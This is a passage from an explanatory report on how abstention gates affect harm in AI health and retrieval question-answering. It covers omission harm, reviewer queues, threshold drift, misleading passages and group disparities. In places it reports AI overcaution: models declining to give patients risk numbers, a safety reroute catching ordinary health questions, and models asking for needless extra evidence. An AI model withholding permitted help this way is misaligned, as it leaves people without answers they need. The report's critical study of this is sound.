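If a referral is worth half as much as an immediate correct answer (v = 0.5), k needs to be only about 0.5. If going without an answer does harm, v is negative, and at v = −0.5 an error must do about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The same gate, with the same error rate on answered questions, can therefore be a good choice for a hospital with a pharmacist on call and a bad one for someone with nobody else to ask.

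### Evidence that would establish a safety gain

An evaluator who wants to show that a gate makes people safer needs more than the answered rate:

- **A fixed set of answers.** If the gated and ungated systems draw on the same saved and labelled answers, any difference must come from selection.
- **Rates within each topic.** These show whether the gate picks out dangerous answers or only avoids a dangerous subject.
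- **Rival gates at the same coverage.** Besides a random gate, these should include a plain confidence threshold and a short word list, to test whether a more elaborate gate is worth its cost.
- **Values chosen in advance.** The operator decides what a correct answer, a harmful answer and an abstention are worth before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to find a value of k that favours the preferred system.
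- **What happens after an abstention.** The evaluator finds out whether people reached a professional, tried another website or gave up.
- **Outcomes for everyone who asked.** In the best design, chance decides who gets the gated service and who gets the ungated one, and researchers count harm in each group whether or not a person received an answer.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes closer to this standard than tests that only count wrong answers. It grades harm by severity, compares AI systems with a reference that does nothing, and includes a randomised study of doctors working with AI.

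A trial that measures harm to people would often have to be large. If 6% of people came to harm with the ungated service and 3% with the gated one, about 750 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, each group would need about 47,000 people. Actual harm is rarer than harmful answers, because many people check an answer or never act on it. An operator who can't run such a trial can still report how many harmful answers the gate stopped and how many correct ones it withheld.

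## What harm can follow when the system does not answer?

Someone who gets no answer may guess a dose, put off treatment or trust a worse source. This harm of omission can outweigh the harm that a gate prevents.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a gate withholds W answers, M of which would have been harmful. A share o of the people who get no answer come to harm because of it. The gate then prevents M cases of harm and causes o × W. If all the harms are equally severe, it lowers overall harm only when:

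o < M / W

Gate A withholds 200 answers, 40 of them harmful, so it reduces total harm only if fewer than 20% (40/200) of the people left without an answer come to harm as a result. If 25% of the 200 people whose medication questions go unanswered come to harm for that reason, that adds 50 cases to the 20 from the answers shown, for a total of 70, compared with 60 without the gate.

This calculation applies the cost rule's cost of abstaining to a whole group of withheld answers. It can also weight harms by severity. If going without an answer does twice as much damage as a harmful answer, Gate A's limit falls to 10%. The limit also falls to 10% if only half of the people who receive a harmful answer act on it, because the gate then prevents 20 cases of harm instead of 40.

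Gate B, which withholds the 200 least confident answers, stops 30 harmful ones, so its limit is 15%. This makes Gate A look like the safer choice, but the two gates turn away different people. Suppose that going without an answer harms 18% of people with medication questions and 1% of the others, and that Gate B withholds 60 medication answers and 140 general ones:

| | Harm from answers shown | Harm from no answer | Total |
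|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Gate A | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Gate B | 30 | about 12 | about 42 |

Gate A shows fewer harmful answers, but more people come to harm overall, because everyone it turns away has a question about medication.

### How harmful is doing nothing?

*First, do NOHARM* estimates the harm of inaction in medicine. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and 1,000 variants with changed details. The researchers listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale that combines the action's balance of benefit and harm with the severity of the harm. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so.

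A system can make an error of commission, by recommending a harmful action, or an error of omission, by leaving out a needed one. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. A hypothetical system that recommends nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. Omissions made up more than 80% of the tested systems' severe errors.

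The break-even rule limits how many cases a gate could withhold before it did more harm than good, if people then got no help. If withheld cases carry the average 37% risk, the limit for the system with severe errors in 2.9% of cases would be about 8% of cases (2.9/37), even if the gate caught every severe error. For the system with severe errors in 24.6% of cases, the limit would be about 66%.

Even these limits overstate what a gate can prevent, because withholding advice can't repair an omission. If a treatment plan leaves out an essential blood test, hiding the plan doesn't get the test ordered, and it also removes whatever the plan got right. Without a referral, a gate could prevent only the errors of commission, which were less than a fifth of the severe errors.

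The ratings describe potential harm to a patient whose doctor follows the advice exactly. The software that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, so the share of omissions may be too high. The cases are also difficult ones that doctors had chosen to refer to a specialist. The 37% therefore can't be used as the value of o for a service that answers the general public.

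More caution can also make advice less safe. *Can't Trust AI Doctors* (ZDNet Korea, 2025) reported on the first version of the study, in which advice was safest at a moderate level of caution. Telling GPT-5 to be less cautious made its advice safer. In this study, caution meant avoiding uncertain treatments within a plan rather than declining the whole case.

### Doing nothing and referring

The "do nothing" reference leaves out every useful action, including referrals and follow-up appointments. A system that abstains but tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance may have taken the most important action in the case. The 37% therefore does not estimate the harm that follows an abstention with a referral.

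A referral can also be wrong. In one simplified NOHARM example, sending a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection to the emergency room counts as inappropriate or harmful. A gate that gives everyone the same message to see a doctor will send some people to care they don't need and may understate the urgency for others.

The harm also depends on why the system abstains. *When silence is safer* (2026), a review of abstention in healthcare, treats abstention formally as a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions with uncertain results. It finds two main motives for abstaining in the literature, uncertainty and safety. Someone turned away because the model is unsure still needs an answer from another source, but if the request is dangerous, the operator wants the person to go without one.

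What matters for the break-even rule is where people go next. The overall rate is an average over the routes they take:

o = Σ pᵢ × oᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who take route i, and oᵢ is the share of those people who come to harm. The table gives invented figures for the 200 people whom Gate A turns away, on a day when a pharmacist is available to half of them and on a day when no pharmacist is available:

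| Next step | Share harmed | Pharmacist: people | Pharmacist: harmed | No pharmacist: people | No pharmacist: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the pharmacist | 2% | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches elsewhere | 20% | 60 | 12 | 120 | 24 |
| Gets no help | 35% | 40 | 14 | 80 | 28 |
| Total | | 200 | 28 | 200 | 52 |

On the day with the pharmacist, o is 14%, below the limit of 20%, and total harm is 48 cases. On the day without the pharmacist, o is 26% and total harm is 72 cases. The gate is the same on both days, and so is the 2.5% harm rate among answered questions.

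### A second attempt

A system can retry a question before leaving the user without an answer. *Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023) gave an early account of this idea. Its system retries each question that a gate has declined and answers only if its new confidence reaches the threshold.

Their main method rescores the model's ten most probable answers. A second model, trained on the first model's right and wrong answers, scores each candidate, and the software averages that score with the original probability. On SQuAD, with a threshold of 0.48, this raised coverage from 69.9% to 80.9% and the error rate among answered questions from 21.9% to 24.8%.

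An operator could also raise coverage by lowering the original threshold, so Varshney and Baral compared this with the second attempt at equal coverage. Lowering the threshold gave an error rate of 25.8%, one point higher than the second attempt. Those rates cover all answers, and the added answers were much less accurate. By these figures, about 44% of the answers added by the second attempt were wrong, compared with about 51% of those added by lowering the threshold. For a medication question, a referral may well be better than an answer with a 44% chance of being wrong. The test used a model with only 11 million parameters so that there would be plenty of errors to correct, and current models may do much better.

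Varshney and Baral also considered showing the person two to five candidate answers and letting them choose. They counted this as a success whenever the list included the right answer. A specialist might recognise it, but someone who had to ask about a drug's maximum dose probably wouldn't.

Some services send the question to another model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that sends requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguard on 500 health questions from a public set of search queries. The safeguard rerouted 243 (48.6%), including 27 of the 30 that contained the word "cancer". It rerouted only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. It sent "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" to the older model,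 but not the same question about high blood pressure.

Rerouting does little harm if the other model answers well, but Adiniaev and colleagues did not record its answers. They were more worried about another 21 questions, where the safeguard stopped Fable 5 partway through its answer. An answer that says a drug is usually safe but stops before naming the exceptions could be worse than no answer. Evaluators should count these cases separately, since they are neither complete answers nor full abstentions.

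### A clarifying question

If someone asks for a child's dose of ibuprofen without giving the child's weight, the best response is to ask for the weight. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models ask when they should. They took 50 synthetic patients and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each one, which made 200 tests. The model could diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. It wasn't told how much evidence remained hidden. If it asked, it picked one item from a list, received the patient's recorded answer, and then had to diagnose or defer.

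At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 tests. When they already had all of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more half of the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. In a real service, Qwen's extra requests would waste people's time without improving their answers.

Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked for useful evidence. In 105 tests, they compared the item it requested with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own choice and 57.1% after the random one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.052). The evidence for an increase in correct diagnoses was weaker still. If the requested evidence makes a model more likely to give a diagnosis but no more accurate, it can turn a safe deferral into a wrong diagnosis.

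They then compared Qwen's results with those of a version that could only diagnose or abstain. The option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones, so neither version was clearly better. Asking was easier in the test than in a real conversation, because the model chose from a list of relevant questions and the record always supplied an answer. A real patient may not know the answer, or may leave before giving it.

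### Human reviewers and delay

A human reviewer helps only if the reviewer's answer is better than the one the system withheld. *First, do NOHARM* included a trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for the benchmark's cases. They did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Sending a specialist question to a generalist could therefore replace a fair answer with a worse one. But the physicians and the AI tended to make different errors, and a good gate sends people the cases that the model gets wrong.

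RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 200 cases, includes a score for handing over uncertain cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best handover score, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy. On the main measure, which rewards correct answers and penalises confident errors, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. Even if a model handed these cases to the radiologists, many would remain unsolved.

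Reviewers may also pay little attention to a warning. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of a tool that alerted clinicians to possible mistakes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the tool's outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. These alerts were about a clinician's own work, not questions that a system had declined, but a busy reviewer could treat both the same way.

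Even a good reviewer has limited time. Suppose the service receives its 1,000 questions over 24 hours, one pharmacist is always on duty, and all 200 questions that Gate A withholds go to the pharmacist. A review takes six minutes on average, so the pharmacist can handle μ = 10 questions an hour, and λ = 8.33 arrive. If questions arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from question to answer:

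time = 1 / (μ − λ)

This is 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. If the operator also withholds 30 general questions, chosen at random, coverage falls from 80% to 77%, the pharmacist receives 9.58 questions an hour, and the average time rises to 2.4 hours. At 76% coverage or lower, questions arrive at least as fast as the pharmacist can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

If the pharmacist's answers harm 2% of people and each hour of waiting harms another 5%, the results are:

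| | 80% coverage | 77% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to an answer | 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Harm from answers shown | 20 | about 19 |
| Harm after referral | 10 | about 32 |
| Total | 30 | about 51 |

The 30 extra referrals prevent about one harmful answer and cause about 22 cases of harm, mostly among people whose medication questions were already in the queue. The operator should therefore set the threshold and the number of staff together. Answering urgent questions first would also help, but the gate would need to estimate urgency as well as the chance of error.

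### Searching elsewhere or giving up

People who leave without an answer are the hardest to study, because the service usually cannot track them afterward. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that misinformation is common online, but they did not observe what anyone did after a rerouted or interrupted answer. The NOHARM cases do not show what people do without an answer either, because they concern doctors who already had a specialist to ask.

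*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would put a number on words that describe a medical risk. The models often declined, although earlier research had found that patients want numbers. They declined more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. According to the study, anxious and seriously ill patients are also more likely to look for health information online, so these abstentions may affect people who will then search elsewhere.

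An operator can estimate o by contacting a sample of people whose questions the gate left unanswered and asking what they did and what happened. If 28 of 200 had been harmed, as in the example with a pharmacist, the estimate would be 14%, with a 95% interval of 9.9% to 19.5%. The whole interval is just below Gate A's limit of 20%. The main risk is that people who were seriously harmed don't reply, which would make the gate look safer than it is.

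## Do gates keep working on new questions, misleading sources and different groups?

An operator chooses a gate's threshold using past questions, but the users, documents and sometimes the model later change. Any of these changes can raise the error rate among the answers shown, even if the original test was sound.

### Why a threshold stops working

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 50 of which have no answer. For answerable questions, the gate shows 60% of the answers, and a tenth of those are wrong. For unanswerable questions, it shows 30% of the answers, all of them wrong. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes:

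| Situation | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 585 | 72 | 12.3% |
| All scores rise, so the gate shows 80% of answers to answerable questions (a fifth of them wrong) and 50% of answers to unanswerable ones | 785 | 177 | 22.5% |
| Scores stay the same, but a fifth of the answers shown to answerable questions are now wrong | 585 | 129 | 22.1% |
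| 300 questions have no answer instead of 50 | 510 | 132 | 25.9% |

If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking of the answers is as good as before, and the operator can restore the old results by raising the threshold. A weaker link between scores and correctness is harder to notice because the gate still shows 585 answers. The operator would have to check a sample of them to find the extra errors. When more questions have no answer, the error rate doubles, even though the gate treats each kind of question as before. In that case, a separate score for answerability, like the one Wagner tested, would probably help more than a stricter confidence threshold.

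A model's scores can shift simply because the number of answer options changes. A model that is guessing gives each option a probability of about 25% if there are four options, but 10% if there are ten. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests that a single cut-off on the highest probability therefore doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. The study tested gates in nine altered environments, with three runs in each. With an error limit of 10%, one gate exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests with one model and in 3 of 27 with another. Its average error rates were 6.4% and 4.8%, so an operator who looked only at the averages would have missed these failures.

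A threshold from another dataset can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and applied them to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the Qwen and Gemma models, the gate abstained on every question. It also abstained on every question when thresholds set on Natural Questions were applied to TriviaQA. The paper concludes that thresholds can't be transferred between such datasets. But adding TriviaQA examples to the calibration data didn't help, so the problem may have been the score or the strictness of the limit. Dong and Shinnou found usable thresholds when they calibrated and tested on TriviaQA, though with different models and a different score.

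Some thresholds still work on a new dataset. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact kept error rates broadly in line with their targets on FactScore, although the trade-off between errors and coverage was worse than on LongFact. The transfer may have worked because both datasets involve long factual texts. *Knowing When to Quit* reports a closer match, with abstention rates within 1.2 percentage points of their targets on average. But that test split one dataset into random halves, so it shows only that the calibration sample was large enough, not how the thresholds would perform on different kinds of questions.

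### When the best score changes

A new dataset can also change which score works best. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, compared three scores for deciding whether a retrieved passage can answer a question. A bi-encoder turns the question and the passage into separate lists of numbers and measures how close they are. A cross-encoder reads both together and rates the passage's relevance. An extractive reader looks for an answer in the passage and computes how strongly it prefers "no answer" to the best candidate. The AUROCs for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions were:

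| Score | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Extractive reader | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The scores rank in the opposite order on SQuAD and on MS MARCO, a set of search queries, so an operator who picked the best score on one dataset would have the worst score for the other. The extractive reader was trained on SQuAD and the cross-encoder on MS MARCO, so each performed best on its own training dataset. A company's manuals resemble neither dataset, so Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend calibrating a gate on the kind of material it will handle.

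### Missing and misleading passages

Most systems that retrieve documents rely on the model to notice when the documents don't contain the answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan tested whether models also notice when the documents are wrong. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, gives a model the same question with four different sets of five passages:

- **Supportive:** every passage is one that contains the answer, with repeats to fill the five places.
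- **Degraded:** three places hold such passages, and two hold related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a false answer, and the other four lack any answer.

Software created each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. For a question about the president of India, it replaced "Ram Nath Kovind" with "Jaime Jarrín" without changing the rest of the sentence. A model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two.

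Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from two passages. The software could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, they answered at most 3% of the questions in the missing condition, and at most 1% of those that also had a misleading version. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. A misleading passage appears to contain enough information, so it doesn't appear to meet the prompt's condition for abstaining.

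The results for all five methods, averaged over the models and datasets, were:

| Method | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers withheld, supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
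| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that a model got right with the simple instruction and supportive passages.

The conflict check asks the model the question again without any passages. If the model gives a different answer from memory, with a stated confidence of at least 50, the system abstains. This caught many planted errors, but it also often made the system abstain when the passage was correct and the model's memory was wrong. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had a misleading version. The check had almost no effect with Phi on HotpotQA, because Phi declined to answer 95% of the questions without passages, which left no second answer to compare.

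The contradiction check uses a separate model to test whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It withheld fewer correct answers, but it cannot catch an error when the memory and the passage give the same wrong answer.

The value of either check depends on how common misleading passages are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions retrieve a misleading passage and the rest retrieve supportive ones. Compared with the simple instruction, the conflict check would stop about 28 answers based on misleading passages. It would also stop about 410 answers based on supportive ones, including about half of those that would have been correct. The contradiction check would stop about 28 answers based on misleading passages and 220 based on supportive ones. An operator would need to expect a lot of misinformation, or very serious errors, before either check was worthwhile. Setiawan presents both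 as diagnostic tools, not as something to deploy.

These results come from small, compressed models run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models may know enough to reject more of the false passages. The test also never included a true passage alongside the false one. A real search might return both, which would let the models compare them.

The way the misleading passages were constructed could also bias the results. In a sample of 200 replacements, 13% were clearly broken, such as one in which Indonesia fought the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Excluding them raised the average rate of answering across all five methods in the misleading condition only from 33.0% to 34.1%. Questions that allowed a clean replacement were easier than the others. Setiawan argues that this makes the result conservative, but a simple factual question may also make a false passage more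 convincing. This difference in difficulty can't explain the contrast between missing and misleading passages, because both conditions used the same questions.

### Does retrieval help a model abstain?

GRAB-RAG compares good documents with bad ones, so it doesn't show whether retrieval in general makes models better or worse at abstaining. Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about this.

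Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody can know yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches.

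Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from roughly 54% to 48%. Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found a much larger effect in the other direction. Their 300 unanswerable questions concern features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025. The system could search only the older pages. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, when the older pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The averages for 27 models, some of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, were:

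| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Up to three retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: model denied that the item or feature exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: accuracy (700 questions) | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

In these studies, repeated searching made abstention worse. In the Minecraft test, letting the model request more passages lowered correct abstention by 10 points and barely improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one retrieval, but after searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention continued to get worse.

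A likely reason is that searches tend to find material that looks like an answer. In the study by Xie and colleagues, models abstained correctly only 16% to 20% of the time when everything retrieved seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when everything retrieved indicated that the question had no answer. These figures cover different questions, so the documents may not be the only cause of the difference. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are also rare, because people write about what they know. They made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions.

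The studies disagree about the effect of using any retrieval, and the number of searches doesn't explain this, because even with repeated retrieval the Minecraft models abstained far more often than with none. Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Thakur and colleagues count it as a failure if a model denies that copper horse armour exists, because the model can't know this, whereas rejecting the premise is the right response to a question about tiger eggs. If denials counted as abstentions in the Minecraft test, the three rates would be about 50%, 70% and 64%, so retrieval would still help, but by much less.

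The kind of question may explain the rest of the gap. The wording alone is enough for a model to classify "Who won the 2030 World Cup?" as unanswerable, so passages can only distract it. The question about horse armour looks ordinary unless the model is also given a list of armour types that doesn't include copper. This explanation would fit both results, but neither study tested both kinds of question on the same system.

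Adding examples of appropriate abstention to the prompt can recover some of the lost abstentions. When Xie and colleagues tested this on six models with search, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. GRAB-RAG suggests that such a prompt would help less when a passage is false but convincing.

### Groups of users

A gate can work well on average and badly for some of the people who use it. Suppose a service receives 800 questions in English and 200 in Welsh, and its model is better at English:

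| | English | Welsh | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a gate | 640 / 800 = 80% | 120 / 200 = 60% | 760 / 1,000 = 76% |
| Coverage with the gate | 600 / 800 = 75% | 100 / 200 = 50% | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
| Answered accuracy | 570 / 600 = 95% | 65 / 100 = 65% | 635 / 700 = 90.7% |
| Correct answers withheld | 70 of 640 (11%) | 55 of 120 (46%) | 125 of 760 (16%) |

Accuracy rises for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 30 points. People who write in Welsh also lose nearly half of their correct answers.

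Jones, Sagawa and colleagues appear to have been the first to demonstrate this effect, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models tend to learn a misleading shortcut from each. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

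Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the classifiers identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as they abstained more.

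Jones and colleagues compared each gate with a reference that shows the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the Welsh example, the gate shows 84% of all correct answers and 27% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares equally to both languages would give an accuracy of about 92% in English and 82% in Welsh, shrinking the gap to about 10 points. Nobody could build this reference, because it requires knowing which answers are right, but the comparison shows how much of the disparity comes from the gate being worse at spotting errors in one group. The real gates did substantially worse than the reference for the worst-off groups.

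To explain why abstaining can lower a group's accuracy, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A gate with threshold τ shows right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. If the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, answered accuracy is:

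accuracy = Φ(μ − τ) / (Φ(μ − τ) + Φ(−μ − τ))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a group with μ = 0.5, raising τ from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 69% to 82%. For a group with μ = −0.25, the same change reduces accuracy from 40% to 32%, because the model is wrong more often than right in that group and its most confident answers are the least accurate. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric distributions of margins.

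When they trained classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, the gate improved accuracy for all groups. This partial remedy needs group labels during training, which a developer may not have.

Later work on classifiers raises similar concerns. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining lowered the overall error rate but didn't make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained had the best results on five of six fairness measures.

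There is less evidence on language models that write their own answers. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly abstained on ambiguous questions about people, so their near-zero bias scores may only reflect the abstentions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* controls errors separately for each group, which means groups with high error rates get fewer answers. In the Welsh example, a separate 10% limit for each language would make the shown answers more reliable but leave even more Welsh questions unanswered.

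### What to test again after a change

An operator doesn't need to repeat every test after every change:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | Coverage and answered error at the current threshold; the AUROC of the score; any probe or filter fitted to the old model |
| The documents or search method | The same questions with the right passage present, removed, and replaced by a false one; different limits on the number of searches |
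| The users | Coverage, answered error, answered harm and withheld correct answers for each topic and group; the share of unanswerable questions; what people do after an abstention |

Changes that seem like improvements also need testing. Thakur and colleagues added two common refinements to their search, rewriting the question and reordering the passages by relevance. Together, these refinements lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested.

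Coverage is the easiest rate to monitor because nobody has to mark any answers. A sudden change in coverage suggests that the scores or the questions have shifted. But coverage can stay the same while errors increase, so the operator also needs to mark a regular sample of the answers shown. If the true error rate is 10%, a random sample of 100 answers will contain 16 or more wrong ones only about 4% of the time. An operator who marks a sample every month and investigates whenever it contains at least 16 wrong answers would have a false alarm about once every two years. In the Welsh example, such a sample would include only about 14 answers in Welsh, so the operator should sample each language separately.
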